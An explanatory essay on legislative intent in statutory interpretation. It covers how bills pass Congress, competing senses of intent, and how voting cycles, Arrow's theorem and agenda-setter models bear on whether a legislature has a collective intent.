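# Legislative Intent Under Social Choice Theory: Voting Cycles, Agenda Control and the Purposes Read into Statutes

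## How statutes are made and what people mean by legislative intent

Legislative intent is what people say a legislature, as a body, meant or aimed at when it passed a statute. Judges look for it when the words of a statute leave a case in doubt. The legal scholar John Manning, citing opinions from 1812 to 1975, writes in *Inside Congress's Mind* that the US Supreme Court has named intent as the touchstone for interpreting statutes for almost its whole history. In 1933, Chamberlain wrote in *The Courts and Committee Reports* that American courts had "universally declared" a duty to follow the intent of Congress and not to legislate themselves.

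Congress, however, consists of 435 Representatives and 100 Senators, and a majority in each chamber must agree only on a text. Some scholars conclude that a legislature has no intent beyond, at most, the intent to enact the text it voted for. This view is called intent scepticism. One version draws on the procedures through which bills pass and on social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision.

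### From bill to statute in the US Congress

Only a member of the House or the Senate can introduce a bill, though non-partisan lawyers employed by each chamber usually help with the legal wording. The bill must then pass a series of veto gates, stages at which one person or group can stop it. If it fails at any gate, the status quo, meaning the law already in force, remains. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual order of these stages and notes that many bills do not follow it.

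A bill must first get past a committee chair. Each bill normally goes to the committee that handles its subject, and because every committee receives far more bills than it can deal with, the chair picks the few that get attention. This makes the chair an agenda setter, someone who decides which proposals come to a vote and in what order. The committee then holds a "markup", a meeting at which members vote on amendments, and a majority must agree to send the bill on. A committee report explaining the provisions often accompanies the bill. Such reports, together with drafts, amendments and floor debates, make up the bill's legislative history.

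In the House, the leaders of the majority party largely decide what reaches the floor, and they have two main ways to bring a bill there. Under "suspension of the rules", the House debates the bill for 40 minutes, allows no floor amendments, and needs a two-thirds vote to pass it. Otherwise the Rules Committee, where the majority party outnumbers the minority nine to four, writes a special rule for the bill. The rule usually permits only amendments listed in advance, or none. The House votes on the rule before the bill, so a member who would have preferred a different version may never get to vote for one.

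In the Senate, a bill that has passed the House may face another committee and chair, and it can reach the floor quickly only if no Senator objects. A simple majority has no general power to end debate on the floor, so opponents can filibuster, which means prolonging debate, or threatening to, in order to prevent a final vote. To stop them, at least 16 Senators must sign a motion for "cloture", and two days of session later three-fifths of the Senate, usually 60 Senators, must vote for it. After up to 30 more hours of consideration, the Senate votes on the bill itself, which needs only a simple majority to pass. After the midterm elections of November 2026 the Democrats are due to hold 56 seats, and Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, points out that they will still need Republican votes for most legislation. If all 56 stayed together,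 four Republicans would be pivotal players, people whose agreement a bill needs in order to pass. Some Democrats want to change the cloture rule, which the Senate made for itself.

Both chambers must then approve identical text. Often the second chamber accepts what the first passed. When it does not, the two send amendments back and forth, or appoint a conference committee whose compromise each chamber can accept or refuse but cannot amend. The approved bill goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Two-thirds of those voting in each chamber can override a veto, but they rarely do, so members who want a law usually accommodate the president's position well before the bill reaches the White House.

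All this makes a common intent harder to find. A threatened filibuster or a shortage of floor time may shape the bill's final wording as much as anything a member argued in debate, and Manning notes that such pressures may not appear in the record.

A parliament on the British model has fewer veto gates than Congress. Ministers normally lead the majority in the lower house and control most of its timetable, so a government can usually pass its bills in close to the form it wanted. The upper house can delay most bills but cannot block them permanently. The Oxford scholar Richard Ekins, whose work Manning discusses, thinks this difference matters because Congress's many veto players can make a law less coherent and so harder to treat as one reasoned choice. Arguments about legislative intent that rest on the number of veto gates are therefore strongest for Congress and do not apply to every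 legislature.

### Four things called intent

Legislative intent would be ambiguous even if a legislature had only one member. In his 1966 article *Legislative Intent*, the philosopher Gerald MacCallum began with that case and distinguished seven questions that "what was the legislator's intent?" could mean. Did he mean to enact anything? Was this the draft he thought he was endorsing? Did it contain the words he thought it did? Did those words mean what he thought they meant? How did he intend others to understand them? What did he want the statute to achieve? What did he want it to do for his career?

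People use "legislative intent" to mean four things: the intent to pass a text, the meaning members intended its words to carry, the results they expected, and the wider purpose they hoped to serve.

An invented by-law, "No vehicles in the park", shows how much these can differ. Lawyers have argued about this wording for decades, as the Congressional Research Service (2018) recounts, and have tested it on bicycles, pushchairs, drones, an ambulance and a wartime truck mounted as a memorial. Suppose a town council adopts it by seven votes to two after a quarrel about delivery vans. Drivers have been cutting through the park to save a few minutes and have narrowly missed people walking there.

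Each of the seven meant to make those five words law. Most sceptics accept that this intent to pass a text exists, but it doesn't help a park keeper decide whether to allow a bicycle.

The seven also had some understanding of the word "vehicles". Suppose they all took it to mean anything with an engine. The by-law would then exclude ambulances but allow bicycles.

As for results, the councillors expected the shops to send their vans round by the main road. Suppose the shops instead buy big pedal cargo bicycles and ride them, fully loaded, down the same paths. Everyone is obeying the by-law exactly as the councillors understood it, but the park is hardly safer than before.

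The councillors' wider purpose was to protect people on foot. Under that purpose, the cargo bicycles should be kept out and the ambulance let in, but the intended meaning gives the opposite result in both cases. The truck on its pedestal has an engine, so the word covers it, yet it endangers nobody. The result also depends on how broadly one states the purpose. "Keep delivery traffic out", "keep walkers safe" and "keep the park peaceful" all fit what the councillors did, but they give different answers about a family car moving at walking pace.

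MacCallum warned that a legislator can go wrong in two ways. People may not understand his words as he expected, or they may understand them and still not behave in a way that produces the result he wanted. The council made the second mistake with cargo bicycles. A judge who stretches "vehicles" to cover them, so that the by-law will work, hides the mistake and gives the word a meaning the councillors did not choose. MacCallum accepted that legislators might be delighted by such a reading, but he doubted whether one could call it faithful to their intentions without saying which intentions one meant.

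As for careers, one of the seven may have voted yes only to please a brother-in-law who owns a filling station on the main road. That is also an intent in the ordinary sense, but MacCallum thought judges were unlikely to give it any weight.

The Mann Act of 1910 made it a federal crime to help transport a woman across a state line for prostitution, debauchery "or for any other immoral purpose". In *Caminetti v. United States* (1917), the Supreme Court had to decide whether this covered a man who had travelled with a willing companion, with no money involved. Jones, in *The Plain Meaning Rule and Extrinsic Aids* (1939), thought it "perfectly clear" that the bill's author and the committees had not intended to punish such conduct. When members raised this point in the House, Representative Mann assured them that he was after only "vice as a business". The majority still upheld the conviction,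 because it found the words plain and refused to look at the record. It called the wording the sole evidence of legislative intent, while Justice McKenna, in dissent, accused it of disregarding that intent. The majority used "intent" to mean what the text conveyed, and McKenna used it to mean what the lawmakers had in mind.

### Intentionalism, purposivism and textualism

Intentionalists hold that an interpreter should look for what the enacting legislature decided or, failing that, what it would have decided had it faced the case. Richard Posner, a scholar and judge, called this second task "imaginative reconstruction" in 1983, because the judge tries to imagine how the legislators would have thought about the case. Committee reports and statements by a bill's sponsors are natural evidence for this, and Manning describes how the Supreme Court came to treat them as authoritative in the decades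 after the New Deal of the 1930s. In the park case, an intentionalist would want to see the council's minutes.

Purposivists hold that interpreters should read a statute to carry out its purpose, whether the text states that purpose or readers have to infer it. They start from the problem the legislature was trying to solve and ask whether a proposed reading helps to solve it, so they would probably let the ambulance through. Henry Hart and Albert Sacks, who gave the approach its best-known form in the 1950s, told judges to presume that reasonable people had been pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably, unless the statute made the contrary unmistakable. Purposivists are more willing than textualists to use legislative history, though they need not claim that anyone in the legislature thought about the case at hand.

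Textualists hold that interpreters should apply the meaning a reasonable reader would give the enacted words, read with the rest of the law. They consider purpose only to the extent that the text makes it evident, and they distrust goals that judges infer from speeches and reports. Justice Antonin Scalia and Judge Frank Easterbrook led the modern movement beginning in the 1980s. A textualist would ask what "vehicles" ordinarily means in a rule about parks, and might consult other by-laws that use the word.

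Purposivism and textualism are the two dominant schools of statutory interpretation in American courts today, and the Congressional Research Service stresses how much they share. Both treat the legislature as supreme in making law. Both also accept that the legislature's actual intent about the precise dispute before a court is usually unknowable, so they construct an intent from outward evidence. They disagree about which evidence to use and what judges are competent to do with it.

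### Radin, Landis and the doubt about group intent

Lawyers doubted collective intent long before anyone applied voting theory to it. Oliver Wendell Holmes, the future Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1899 that courts ask what a statute means, not what the legislature meant. The best-known attack came in 1930, when Max Radin published "Statutory Interpretation" in the *Harvard Law Review*. Radin was one of the legal realists, who thought that the reasons judges give often conceal how they really decide.

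He pointed out that two or three people draft a statute, many members vote against it, and those who vote for it often have different ideas of what they are approving. A statute also uses general terms, such as "vehicle", that cover countless particular things. He wrote that the chance that several hundred legislators all pictured the same particulars was "infinitesimally small", and that the chance that they all pictured the one now in court, and drew the line at the same place, was smaller still. Even if all their minds did match, he argued, the only evidence most members leave is a vote, and a member may acquiesce in a bill for any of hundreds of reasons.

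Radin joked that even venturesome mathematicians would hardly try to compute the odds of legislators sharing an intent, but a rough estimate is possible. A majority of the full House is 218 votes. If each of those members had a 90% chance of having settled the disputed case in the same way, independently of the others, the chance that all 218 did so would be 0.9 to the power of 218, or about one in ten billion. But members read the same committee report and take cues from the same colleagues, so their views are likely to line up far more often than the assumption of independence implies. Solan (2005), in *Private Language, Public Laws*, uses that sort of reliance to defend legislative intent, arguing that a group can adopt the intent of the few to whom it left the details. Radin had anticipated something of the kind. He conceded that one might in an extreme case learn everything that a draftsman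 or a small committee had in mind, but asked what that would reveal about the hundreds who merely approved.

James Landis, then a professor at Harvard, replied in the same volume of the review. He distinguished two senses of "intent": the meaning legislators intended and the purpose they pursued. As MacCallum summarises him, Landis held that intended meaning is a common but not invariable feature of lawmaking, and that the records of the proceedings clearly reveal it where it exists. The distinction weakens Radin's argument, because hundreds of members who never thought about ambulances may well have agreed on keeping walkers safe. Jones concluded that judges should settle unforeseen cases in whatever way advances the legislators' objectives. But legislators agree more easily on vaguer aims, which settle fewer cases.

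MacCallum, looking back after 36 years, thought that neither camp had settled the question. Radin's followers stopped talking about intent and talked instead about the "purposes" and "policies" of statutes, without showing that Radin's objections didn't apply to these too. Landis's followers fell back on phrases such as "objective footprints", which could at most be evidence of an intent. MacCallum also noticed that hardly anyone in either camp denied that a legislature would have an intention if every member of the majority that voted for a bill shared it. They disagreed about whether that many members ever do, and whether anyone could find out.

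The newer objection would hold even if a judge could read every member's mind. Easterbrook and the political scientist Kenneth Shepsle, who in 1992 called Congress a "they" and not an "it", drew it from social choice theory. Majorities may prefer A to B, B to C and also C to A, and then the version that becomes law depends on which proposals came to a vote, in what order, and on what members traded for their support. If so, a statute records who controlled the agenda and what bargains they struck, and there may be no common will behind it.

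## Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, showed that a majority can have circular preferences even when every voter's own preferences are orderly. An example needs only three options. The economist Kenneth Arrow, in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), took his from proposals before Congress to pay for schools: aid to public schools only (A), aid to both public and church schools (B), or no federal aid (C). Arrow thought Congress had produced a circle over these proposals. Here are the same options, with invented numbers, in a chamber of 100 members:

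| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | A (public schools only) | B (all schools) | C (no aid) |
| 33 | B (all schools) | C (no aid) | A (public schools only) |
| 32 | C (no aid) | A (public schools only) | B (all schools) |

The 35 want to help public schools but would rather help all schools than none. The 33 come from districts with many church schools and would rather have no aid than a scheme that excludes those schools. The 32 dislike federal spending and prefer less of it to more.

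A beats B 67–33, with the 35 and the 32 voting together. B beats C 68–32, with the 35 joining the 33. But C beats A 65–35, because the 33 and the 32 both prefer no aid to aid for public schools alone. This majority cycle leaves the chamber without a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote.

Each member has a consistent, or transitive, ranking, meaning that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The majority has no such ranking because it is a different set of people in each vote. Every member wins two of the three votes and loses the other. Near-ties do not explain the result, since almost two-thirds of the chamber supports each winner.

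Suppose A becomes law, and a court must decide whether the money can pay for a school bus that also carries church-school pupils. The cycle doesn't make the words of A less clear, so a judge who relies on the words alone can ignore it. A judge who asks what most members wanted has a harder question to answer. Most preferred A to B, which counts against the bus. Most also preferred B to C, meaning they would rather help church schools than help nobody, which counts in its favour. And most preferred C, no scheme at all, to A, which might be a reason to read the whole statute narrowly.

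### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps some better method than voting on pairs would reveal what the chamber really wanted. Arrow's theorem closes off most of that hope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the modern version, which concerns any rule that takes each member's ranking of the options and returns a ranking for the group. With three or more options and two or more members, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

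- *A complete and transitive ranking.* For any two versions of a bill, the rule must place one above the other or declare a tie, and the results must never run in a circle.
- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule must work whatever rankings the members bring. If members may be indifferent between options, there are 13 ways to rank three versions of a bill, so even a committee of three can present 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 combinations.
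- *The Pareto condition.* If every member strictly prefers one version to another, the group's ranking must do so too.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The group's ranking of two versions must depend only on how members rank those two. A floor vote between a bill and an amended bill works like this, because the clerk counts preferences on that pair and ignores what members think of a third version.
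- *No dictator.* There must be no member whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever everyone else wants. A committee chair who can block a bill is powerful but is no dictator in this sense, because the chair cannot make the chamber pass one.

Independence is the hardest of these to grasp. Suppose the chamber used a points system called the Borda count, with two points for a first choice and one for a second. A would get 102 points, B 101 and C 97, so the chamber would rank A above C. If six of the 35 then moved B above A, while still putting C last, A would drop to 96 points and C would stay at 97. The chamber would now rank C above A, even though no member had changed their mind about those two. Whether "the chamber" prefers public-school aid to no aid would then depend on what six members think about church schools.

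The conditions conflict because together they concentrate power in smaller and smaller groups. Suppose a group can get A ranked above B when everyone else wants the opposite. Suppose also that its members rank A first, B second and C third, while everyone else puts B first. The group gets A ranked above B, and unanimity puts B above C, so transitivity puts A above C. This result doesn't depend on how the others rank A and C, so by independence the group can get A ranked above C whatever the others think. The same argument with the options in other orders extends the group's power to every pair. Arrow's own proof, for a society of two people, relies on a similar step.

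Suppose that, of the 100 members, the 68 who prefer B to C are a group with such power. The ranking must then put B above C. If it also puts A above C, the 35 have prevailed against the 65 who prefer C. If it does not, A must fall below B, and the 33 have prevailed against the 67 who prefer A. Either way, a smaller group has prevailed on one pair, and by the argument just given it prevails on all of them. That group can be split in the same way until only one member remains, who is a dictator. The argument can start from the whole chamber because the Pareto condition gives it this power when it is unanimous.

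Majority voting has no dictator, but the group ranking it produces is not always transitive. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko, 2026) reviews proofs that any rule without a dictator that meets the Pareto condition and independence must produce a cycle for some set of voters' rankings.

Dropping any one condition removes the impossibility. Starr and Kravitz (2009), in their lecture notes *Salvaging Majority Rule*, suggest appointing a king, writing a fixed ranking into the constitution regardless of what anyone wants, or using the Borda count. In 1954 the economist James Buchanan questioned the demand for a transitive ranking, arguing that Arrow had transferred a property of individual choice to groups. Arrow later replied that transitivity keeps the outcome from depending on the path a group takes to reach it. Buchanan's objection is a problem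 for believers in legislative intent. If a legislature need not have transitive preferences, a cycle is not a defect, but judges then have less reason to treat the legislature as a single mind with a plan.

Collazo, in *Applying the Rule of Law Subjectively* (2008), challenges the independence condition instead. He argues that a legislature is a political body that may draw arbitrary lines, so it has no duty to satisfy the condition and the theorem cannot disprove legislative intent. He is right that it has no such duty, but deliberative bodies usually decide by a series of votes on pairs, as Arrow observed, and sincere votes on pairs satisfy independence anyway. Bargaining before the vote can let the strength of members' preferences affect the outcome, although vote trading is itself closely connected with cycles.

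### Preferences that prevent cycles

The remaining way to avoid Arrow's result is to drop unrestricted domain, because members' preferences may have a pattern that makes cycles impossible. The economist Duncan Black identified the best-known pattern in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged along a line so that each member has a favourite position, or ideal point, and likes options less and less as their distance from it grows on either side. Black showed that with an odd number of voters, majority voting then gives a transitive ranking, with the median voter's ideal point first. If the issue is how much to spend, any figure below the median member's loses to it, because that member and everyone who wants to spend more make up a majority. Any higher figure also loses, because the median member and everyone who wants to spend less make up a majority too.

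The school-aid preferences do not fit on a line. If they did, nobody would rank the middle option last, but in the invented chamber A, B and C each come last for somebody. The cycle depends on the faction of 33, which prefers no aid to aid for public schools alone. If that faction reversed this preference, nobody would rank A last, the options would line up from no aid through public-school aid to aid for all, and A would beat both rivals, 67–33 and 68–32.

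A chamber of 100 has an even number of members, so ties can still spoil the ranking. In the US Senate, the vice-president's tie-breaking vote has the same effect as a 101st member, and Black's result holds if the vice-president's preferences fit the same line.

Single-peakedness can help even when only some preferences fit it. *Partial single-peakedness* (Feld and Grofman, 1986) builds on simulations by Richard Niemi in which the majority ranking was more likely to be transitive when a larger share of rankings were single-peaked. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites evidence that deliberation sometimes moves preferences towards single-peakedness, which would be a point in favour of legislatures that really debate.

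But many bills settle several issues at once, and a single line cannot represent all the possible versions of such a bill. In 1967 Charles Plott worked out the condition for a proposal to be stable in this case. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) restates his condition for a finite number of voters with smoothly varying preferences, at most one of whom has an ideal point exactly at the proposal. The proposal is safe from small amendments if and only if the voters whose ideal points lie elsewhere can be paired so that the two in each pair want to move it in exactly opposite directions.

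Suppose a committee of five is deciding how much to spend and what share should go to church schools. Each possible bill is a point on a map, with higher spending to the east and a larger church share to the north, and each member prefers bills closer to their own ideal point. One member's ideal point is in the centre, and the other four members' ideal points are due north, south, east and west of it, at any distance. No other bill can beat the central one, since a shift to the north-east, for example, pleases only the northern and eastern members.

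If the southern member's ideal point moves slightly east, a small policy shift just north of due east will please the eastern, northern and southern members, so it passes 3–2. Plott's condition rarely holds because it requires an exact balance, which one new member or one small change of mind can upset. Kramer (1973), in *On a Class of Equilibrium Conditions for Majority Rule*, found that even very modest differences of taste violate the usual conditions for stability when there are several issues. He judged that in most such cases those conditions are probably not much easier to meet than complete unanimity. Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, describe majority rule without artificial restraints on preferences as "almost always in disequilibrium", and Richard McKelvey proved that a series of majority votes can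 then lead to almost any policy.

One exception matters for legislatures. McKelvey and colleagues show that if two of five voters share an ideal point and the other three surround it, that point can be unbeatable without any pairing. Members of a disciplined party vote as if they shared an ideal point, so this kind of instability should threaten a tightly whipped parliament less than a chamber whose members decide for themselves.

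### How likely is a cycle?

Arrow's theorem does not establish how often majority cycles occur, and Arrow himself wrote that the paradox "need not occur". The political scientists Lupia and McCubbins make this point central to their defence of legislative intent in *Lost in Translation* (2005). A rule violates unrestricted domain if it fails for even one combination of rankings, which may be one that no legislature would ever produce, such as every member preferring to undergo the worst torture imaginable. Lupia and McCubbins rightly criticise Shepsle for inferring from the theorem that majorities will "often" lack a best option, a claim that needs other support.

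When three members strictly rank three options, each has six possible rankings, which makes 216 combinations. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A only if each member holds a different one of the three rankings in the school-aid table, which can happen in six ways. The reverse cycle can also happen in six ways. If all combinations are equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 12 in 216, or 5.6%.

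The figure rises with more voters and rises much faster with more options. Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, collects the chances that a Condorcet winner exists. Subtracting them from 100% gives the chance that there is none:

| Voters | 3 options | 5 options | 7 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 16.0% | 23.9% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 20.0% | 29.6% |
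| 15 | 8.2% | 23.5% | 34.6% |
| Limit for very many | 8.8% | 25.1% | 36.9% |

With ten options and very many voters, the chance that no option beats all the others reaches 48.9%. The chance of a cycle somewhere is higher still, because with more than three options a cycle can also occur among the losers while one option beats them all. For three options the chance is 8.8%. Deciding each of the three pairwise votes by coin toss would give 25%, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. The actual figure is lower because each voter's own ranking is consistent.

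All these figures assume that every ranking is equally likely. Real members share parties, constituents and sources of information, and in a large body even a slight systematic lean can greatly change the chance of a cycle. *An Implication of the k-option Condorcet jury mechanism for the probability of cycles* (List and Goodin, 2001) shows that, with three options, such a lean typically moves that chance towards zero as the number of voters grows, but sometimes moves it towards one. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (Caizergues, Durand and colleagues, 2025) notes that if voters lean towards a common ranking, its top option becomes almost certain to win. If they divide 35, 33 and 32 per cent, like the members in the school-aid example, a cycle becomes almost certain.

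Assuming that all rankings are equally likely is therefore not neutral. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* (2003), treat it as the worst case for cycles, but Sauermann, in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives* (2022), points out that some distributions of opinion make a Condorcet winner even rarer. Those distributions require factions whose rankings clash in a particular way, and only the records of real legislatures can show how common such factions are.

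Even under more realistic assumptions, a Condorcet winner is less likely when there are more options. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites simulations by Brandt and Seedig in which 15 voters had preferences based on positions in a space, as political scientists often assume. A Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options but only 59% of the time with 50. A floor vote usually involves a handful of versions, so the lower risk of having no Condorcet winner may be the relevant one for explaining why a bill passed. But a judge trying to reconstruct what the chamber would have decided about an unforeseen case has to consider provisions that nobody drafted, and there may be any number of those.

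## How control of the agenda decides outcomes

An agenda setter can move a law away from what most members want even when their preferences contain no cycle. Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) shows this for a single issue, the size of a public budget, on which the setter makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. The setter, who might be a school superintendent, proposes a figure. If the voters reject it, they get the status quo, which the setter does not control.

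Suppose spending can range from 0 to 10. The status quo is 2, the median member's ideal point is 5, the setter's is 10, and everyone prefers figures closer to their own ideal. The median member is indifferent between 2 and 8, since both are 3 away from 5, and Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter votes for the proposal. Everyone who wants more than 5 also prefers 8 to 2, so 8 passes. The setter proposes 8 because anything higher would lose the median member and everyone who wants less than 5.

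An amendment to 5 would have won, because 5 is the Condorcet winner, but in the US House a special rule can bar members from offering amendments. The vote shows only that a majority would accept 8 rather than keep 2. A judge who read the statute as evidence that most members wanted 8 would be wrong, since a majority preferred every figure between 2 and 8 to the 8 they passed.

The setter's power depends on how bad the status quo is for the median member:

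| Status quo | Most the median member will accept | Setter's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | No change |

In one of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, a highway department wants to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more the department can get voters to spend on the new one, although the best size for a new bridge has little to do with the state of the old one. Romer and Rosenthal also doubted a plan then before Congress to review federal programmes every five years from a base of zero, because the threat of no money could help an agency get a bigger budget for a programme that nobody wanted to lose.

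School budget referendums in Oregon later provided a test. Districts needed voters' approval to spend above a statutory figure, which was based on their 1916 spending and was zero in many districts. From 1987 to 1990, the state guaranteed districts at least the previous year's spending if voters said no. *The twilight of the setter*, by Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, found that this safety net sharply limited the setter's ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the consequences of a no vote. Romer and Rosenthal accepted, however, that legislators have more chances than referendum voters to bargain and to produce their own alternatives.

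### McKelvey's theorem

A setter who can make many proposals on several issues may be able to move the outcome much further. McKelvey proved in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976) that if no policy is unbeatable, cycles extend over the whole space of possible policies, so a chain of majority votes can lead almost anywhere. He extended the result to a wider range of preferences in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979).

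An invented example shows how such a chain works. Three members, Ann, Ben and Cal, can divide at most $90 million among their districts, and each cares only about their own district's share. Each district starts with $30 million.

| Vote | In force (Ann / Ben / Cal) | Proposal | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 / 30 / 30 | 45 / 45 / 0 | Ann, Ben |
| 2 | 45 / 45 / 0 | 88 / 1 / 1 | Ann, Cal |
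| 3 | 88 / 1 / 1 | 0 / 2 / 2 | Ben, Cal |

Each proposal passes by two votes to one, and after three votes every member is worse off than at the start. If Ann controlled the agenda, she would stop after the second vote and keep her $88 million. People often call McKelvey's result the "chaos theorem", but Law & Liberty's *Federalist 10 and the Chaos Theorem, Part I* points out that it does not predict random outcomes. An agenda setter would steer the votes towards the outcome she wanted.

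The theorem requires sincere voting, meaning that members compare only the two options in front of them. Ben votes for the first proposal because 45 is more than 30, and doesn't ask what Ann will propose next. The setter must also know everyone's preferences, face no rival proposals and be able to hold as many votes as she needs. Lupia and McCubbins think these assumptions are too unrealistic to support intent scepticism, partly because real votes take time and effort. Feld, Grofman and Miller found in *Limits on Agenda Control* that, even with sincere voters, a setter can move policy towards the centre of members' opinions much more easily than away from it. They concluded that plausible agendas will probably end near the middle.

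### When legislators look ahead

Experienced legislators consider where a vote will lead. Kenneth Shepsle and the political scientist Barry Weingast studied what an agenda setter can do when voters look ahead in this way in *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (1981), published in a journal in 1984. In their model, the setter announces a list of proposals in advance. Voters then choose between each proposal and whatever has survived so far, working out the consequences before each vote.

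Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, use an example with four policies that makes the difference clear. The setter does not vote, and the three voters have these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The status quo is z, which the agenda setter likes least. A majority prefers y to z, another prefers x to y, and a third prefers w to x. If voters are sincere, she proposes y, then x, then w, and gets w, her favourite.

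If voters look ahead and she must fix her list in advance, the best she can get is x. She schedules x first and y second. Most voters prefer z to x, but they know that if they reject x, y will defeat z. Voters 1 and 2 prefer x to y, so they vote for x, which then defeats y.

She cannot get w this way, because z "covers" it. Policy A covers policy B if a majority prefers A to B and every policy that beats A also beats B. Here z beats w, and so does y, the only policy that beats z. Shepsle and Weingast showed that with a fixed list the setter can reach only policies that the status quo, here z, does not cover. These policies are one or two majority steps from z, and w is three steps away. When bills involve many issues, this limit is often tight.

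The limit depends on the form of the agenda. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* points out that many agendas in Congress and its committees do not pair each new proposal with the survivor of the previous vote. The setter's influence grows again, even over voters who look ahead, once the analysis includes every type of agenda that common parliamentary practice permits.

### Setters who adapt as the votes come in

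Ali and colleagues drop the fixed list and let the setter choose each proposal after seeing how the last vote went, as a committee chair or party leader often can. This gives her more flexibility, but she can no longer commit to a later proposal that she won't want to make when the time comes. They found that she can now get w in three rounds, even though the voters foresee everything she will do.

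Backward induction, which means reasoning from the last round to the first, shows why. In the last round, the setter proposes the policy she likes best among those that can beat the one in force. She proposes y if z is in force, x if y is in force, and w if x is in force.

In the second round, if z is still in force, she proposes y. Voters know that accepting y will lead to x in the last round, while rejecting it will lead to y. Most prefer x to y, so they accept, and the final result is x. If y is already in force, she proposes x. Accepting x leads to w and rejecting it leads to x, and most prefer w to x, so the final result is w.

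In the first round, the status quo is z and the setter proposes y. The voters will end up with w if they accept y and with x if they refuse. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so they accept y. The same two voters then accept x and finally w.

All three voters prefer z, where they started, to w, where they finish. They can't keep z, because if it survived until the last round, voters 2 and 3 would vote to replace it with y. They would have to commit in advance to rejecting y, even though two of them prefer it, and the model gives them no way to do that. A party or a lasting agreement between members might make such a commitment possible.

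The recorded votes would badly mislead anyone trying to infer the voters' preferences. Voter 1 votes to replace z, their favourite, with y, their last choice. Voter 3 then votes to replace y, their favourite, with x, their last choice. Voter 2 votes against x, their favourite, because rejecting it in the second round is the way to get it in the third. A judge who took the votes at face value would wrongly conclude that voters 1 and 3 share the setter's ranking of the policies, which is w, x, y, z.

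A choice is manipulable if, for every policy other than the setter's favourite, there is some alternative that both she and a majority strictly prefer. With a finite number of policies and nobody indifferent between any two, Ali and colleagues prove that the setter always gets her favourite, whatever the status quo, if and only if the choice is manipulable. She may need one round fewer than the number of policies. If a majority in the example preferred x to w, she could improve on z and y but not on x.

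Whether real choices are manipulable depends mostly on how many issues are open. Using the standard model, which treats policies as points in a space, Ali and colleagues show that choices on three or more issues are almost always manipulable, while choices on one or two usually are not. If the agenda setter can also move money between members, any choice is manipulable under simple majority rule, and three rounds are enough to manipulate it. A setter therefore has a reason to attach other matters to a bill, including ones on which she already has what she wants.

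The article calls such a setter "effectively a dictator", but she is not a dictator in Arrow's sense, because she prevails only if the members' preferences are of the right kind. She must also be the only proposer, know what everyone wants and have a deadline. Ali and colleagues cite earlier models in which bargaining can continue indefinitely and the setter is much weaker, because voters who accept one offer must worry about all the later ones. A budget for a particular year has a natural deadline, while a permanent statute has none, although Congress can keep revising the policy for a future year until that year arrives. For example, it extended the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, which were due to expire in 2010, to 2012.

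Experiments give reason to doubt that people bargain as such models predict. In *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025) had groups of three students divide a prize by majority vote. The longest games allowed up to three rounds and ended when an offer was accepted. In theory, when the order of proposers is known, the first can take almost everything, because one of the other two expects the next proposer to leave them out and should accept next to nothing now. But first proposers in the three-round games averaged less than half the prize. At Caltech, students who made offers to a single weak partner kept 77% on average when there was one round, but barely more than 50% when there were three. Voters also cared more about fairness in the longer games, so a generous offer was often close to the proposer's best choice.

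Unlike in this game, a single setter makes every proposal in the 2023 article's game, and the legislature can replace what it has already accepted. *Results on Sophisticated Voting in an Experimental Setting* also found that people look ahead less consistently than theorists often assume. But failing to look ahead would not alone protect the voters in the four-policy example, since y, x and w would each win a sincere vote. Refusing unfair offers, as some of the students did, might protect them better.

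### Stability from rules and committees

*Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle 1979) suggested why legislatures might not keep overturning their own decisions, even if a setter or a chain of amendments can take policy almost anywhere. Legislatures divide their work between committees and restrict what amendments members may offer, and these rules can prevent a cycle from starting. Shepsle and Weingast developed the idea in the following years. They called a result that is stable because of such rules a structure-induced equilibrium.

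Suppose three members are deciding how much to spend on schools and what share should go to church schools, each on a scale from 0 to 10. The first wants spending of 1 and a share of 5, the second wants 4 and 1, and the third wants 6 and 6. If they must vote on one issue at a time, the median position wins on each, giving spending of 4 and a share of 5. No change to either figure alone can win a majority. But the first and second members would both prefer spending of 3 and a share of 4, which is closer to what each of them wants, and together they could pass it. The original result survives only because the rules don't let anyone propose both changes together.

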